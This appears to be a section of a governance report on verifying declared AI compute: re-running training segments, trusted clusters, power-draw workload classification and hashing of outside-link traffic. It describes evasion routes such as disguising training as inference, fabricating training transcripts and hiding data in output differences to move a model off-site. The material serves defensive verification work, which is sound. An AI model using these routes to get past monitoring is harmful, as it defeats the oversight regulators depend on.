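Baker and colleagues think that parties could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. However, their standard is very demanding, since the methods must work against a state whose chip makers, cloud companies and developers all cooperate to deceive the inspector. A domestic regulator has an easier task because it can protect whistle-blowers, enter buildings and prosecute executives, and the chip maker has little reason to help a customer cheat.

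### Re-running part of the declared work

An inspector who can't trust a job log can check it by repeating part of the job. To check a training run, the inspector picks a random pair of consecutive saved copies of the model, retrains from the first using the declared data and settings, and sees whether the result is close to the second. The same method works for inference, where the inspector reruns a random sample of users' requests, and for many scientific simulations.

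Suppose a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ operations, divided into 2,000 equal segments. As with chip inspections, checking 60 segments at random, here by repeating them, gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a problem that affects 5 per cent of the segments. Sixty segments are 3 per cent of the run, or 3 × 10²³ operations, which 1,000 H100s could perform in about nine days at 40 per cent utilisation. A regulator that checks a few of the largest runs each year could afford this, but repeating part of every experiment would be much more expensive.

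A close match shows that the declared training leads to the claimed result. The inspector also needs to know that the developer could not have invented a convincing account of training that never took place. Baker and colleagues list requirements that would make such an account hard to produce. For example, the developer might have to start from weights that it can prove were random and use the training data in a random order. The inspector could also test whether each saved copy of the model remembers the most recent data especially well, as models normally do during training.

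Researchers have done only limited experiments with these tests, and some had already found weaknesses in the first version by the time Shavit wrote. A random data order is also impossible in reinforcement learning where the model generates its own data during training. This gap is important because developers now rely heavily on this kind of training.

Even when a developer reports a training run truthfully, a repeat of that run will gradually diverge from the original because the hardware does not always do arithmetic in exactly the same order. The inspector therefore has to accept small differences. In the experiments that Baker and colleagues cite, these differences were small compared with the signs of a false declaration.

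Developers don't want to give inspectors their weights, data and code. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The company first submits only hashes of its training transcript, so it can't change the contents later. When the inspector decides to check a run, the company loads the real files into the cluster. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the chosen segments and reports whether the test succeeded, so the inspector learns the result without seeing the model. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector should supply and secure the machines, while the company controls everything that leaves the room.

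Some AI chips offer a second method, Confidential Computing. The parties encrypt their information so that only an agreed program on particular hardware can read it, and the hardware signs the program's result. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has used such technology in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. A regulator could use it to test a model without receiving a copy. But the regulator would again have to trust the chips' security, so a trusted cluster seems the better choice where a company has a strong reason to cheat.

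### Telling training from inference by power draw

Workload classification can distinguish training from inference by power draw, without any files. In each training step, the model processes some data, the chips calculate how every weight should change, and then they update the weights. Inference involves only the first stage. During the update, the chips mostly wait for memory, so their power draw drops briefly in a recognisable pattern.

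Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle chip. Their program sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, and they tested it on models whose recordings had not been used to develop it. They also recorded four ways of disguising training as inference. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so a company that used one would train much more slowly even if the inspector missed it.

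Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chips' own sensors instead of installing probes. Their data covered 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised), 40 inference workloads and 19 non-AI workloads. This method costs less, but the operator's software reads the sensors and could send the inspector false readings.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a chip is still doing its declared work. An inspector first records the chip's current during that work, and the monitor later raises an alarm if the current differs. The monitor doesn't need examples of forbidden training. Over a day of testing, it caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds.

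The table compares these results with an older result, reported in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, for classifiers that combined power, network traffic and chip activity.

| Work | Evidence | Tested on | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | Power, network traffic and chip activity | Ten model architectures | 95% accuracy | Not tested systematically |
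| Rahman and Tajdari | The chips' own sensors | Nine types of GPU | 98% accuracy | Detected 43% of the time |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe | One H200, 17 models | 97% accuracy | Detected 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra test |
| Kimpson | Current probe and recordings of declared work | One H200, one small model | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of recordings flagged |

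Both probe experiments used a single chip. A false alarm every 8.8 hours would be tolerable for one chip, but the same rate across 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. An inspector could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off alarms on thousands of chips together, but nobody has yet shown how well this works in a real cluster. The model in Kimpson's experiment also had only 168 million parameters, and a leading model spread over thousands of chips may produce a different pattern.

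The recordings of declared work need as much care as the monitor itself. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, which revealed the mistake. Other faults in the recordings made the monitor miss training, with no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be training, although that test does not reveal every fault.

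*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes measuring a whole site's power draw and looking for the regular rhythm of training steps against a background of smaller jobs. Using one meter would be easier and far cheaper than installing a probe on every chip. However, all the paper's power data came from a mathematical model of a data centre, so the method still needs a test at a real one.

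There is less evidence that network traffic can confirm reported use. The 95 per cent result came from combining traffic with other signals, in settings where operators had no reason to hide anything. No published accuracy figure appears to exist for network traffic alone.

Power readings can also expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used electrical and magnetic signals from chips to reconstruct parts of a model. Their own classifier worked almost as well with only one in every 256 measurements, so an inspector could use a much slower probe, which would probably reveal less. The inspector could also keep only the label "training", "inference" or "other".

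Even a correct label would not show whose model was running, how many operations it had used or whether it was legal. Under a cap like SB 27's, AI agents that do research count towards research compute, but their power readings would look like inference. Baker and colleagues therefore treat classification as a supplement to the six layers. It would be most useful for checking a simple claim, such as that a site only serves users.

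### Recording traffic at the outside link

A data centre has far fewer links to the outside world than between its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a device on every outside link. A company that secretly used the chips would normally need to get the results out, and the results would have to pass through the device. The outside links are also slower and easier to tap than those between chips, and a regulator could add the device to an existing site.

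The device divides the traffic into groups of data packets and computes a hash of each group. The inspector receives only the hashes. The company keeps the original data and a list of which requests and answers belong to each hash. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the company sends the matching requests and answers to a secure verification centre. The centre repeats the work and computes the hashes again. If the new hashes match the originals, the centre confirms this to the inspector without revealing the contents.

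The inspector could guess the content of a very short message by hashing all the likely ones. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or computing one hash for a longer stretch of traffic. They say that using 100 packets per hash eliminates the problem.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any computing, let the company see everything sent to the inspector and let the inspector see whether the company has changed the hashes on the way. The device rewrites parts of the packets that could carry hidden messages and releases packets on a fixed schedule. When it needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them so that neither can choose the result.

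The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. At Abilene, 0.1 per cent of a month's computation could be about 10²⁴ operations. If every record represented the same amount of work, this sampling could detect false records that covered a run at the proposed treaty's limit. Sampling would not reveal a job whose results never left the site, so Cankaya and colleagues would combine the device with a separate check on how busy the chips were.

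So far the device exists only as a design and a Python simulation, which processed about 39 megabits per second. A site with 100,000 chips serving users at full speed would need about 320 gigabits per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Existing technology makes this gap less of a concern: specialised network equipment already handles up to 400 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of such devices to record trades. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a suitable chip for computing the hashes costs $4,000 or less. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

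Storage is affordable too. In their most pessimistic calculation, the company at such a site would keep 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. The inspector's hashes would need another 200 petabytes, though computing one hash for many packets would greatly reduce that. Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than money, since the company would have to keep a year of customers' conversations, including some it might otherwise have deleted.

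The design also requires the inspector to reproduce the models' answers exactly. If the inspector has to allow for small differences, a company could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case a site with 200,000 chips could send out about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to transfer out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact reproduction is becoming more practical. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that makes its model's calculations repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed.

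### What could work under domestic law and under a treaty

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms and considers where each would fit best. The table gives its assessment of those that could help check reports.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Particularly suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Usable now | Domestic law |
| Workload classification | Usable now if operators cooperate; soon if they don't | Domestic law |
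| Customer identity checks | Soon | Domestic law |
| Secure chips that certify what they ran | Needs research | Domestic law |
| Chip location checks by signal delay | Soon | Agreements between two countries |
| Physical inspection | Usable now | Treaties |
| Site power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Treaties |
| Chip registry | Soon | Treaties |
| Chips that count their own operations | Needs research | Treaties |
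| Proof of training from snapshots | Needs research | Treaties |
| Sealed monitoring processor beside the chip | Needs research | Treaties |

These ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature, and they are not fully consistent. The paper describes the mechanisms best suited to domestic law as usable now or soon, yet it rates secure chips that certify their work as needing research. Its rating for workload classification also seems too optimistic, because even in November 2026 the best experiments with outside probes had used only one chip.

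The broader pattern is convincing. A domestic regulator mostly deals with companies that want to save money or avoid rules, and it can rely on infrastructure providers for part of the evidence. Under a treaty, the cheating party may be a government with its own laboratories for examining and altering chips. The paper argues that even then, hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces an inspector can find. Physical inspection is the main exception to the pattern, since it suits treaties well and is usable now.

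A regulator could start now with physical inspections, whistle-blower programmes, staff interviews and site power meters, alongside the record-based audits that infrastructure providers make possible. It could also require developers to save transcripts of their largest training runs and submit hashes of them. Shavit suggested that companies do this voluntarily. The hashes would stop a company from rewriting a transcript before better tests became available, but they would not prove that the transcript was true.

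Electrical current probes, the outside-link recorder and re-running in a trusted cluster are ready for testing on real systems, which all three need. Cankaya and colleagues say a basic demonstration of their recorder would need only one server for users' requests, one recording device and one server for verification. Adding current probes to the same equipment would make sense because they could show whether the chips were doing extra work that never reached the outside link. A second trial on several hundred chips would then give regulators a false-alarm rate they could use. Independent experts should try to deceive both the recorder and the probes before any law relies on them.

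Today's chips are not secure enough to count their own operations reliably, or to record snapshots even when their owner is a hostile state, so both methods depend on new chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years before enough are in use. If chip makers began in January 2027, the new chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. That is years after independent verification is due to start under SB 27, so California would at first have to rely on records, inspections and whatever sensors had passed a trial by then.
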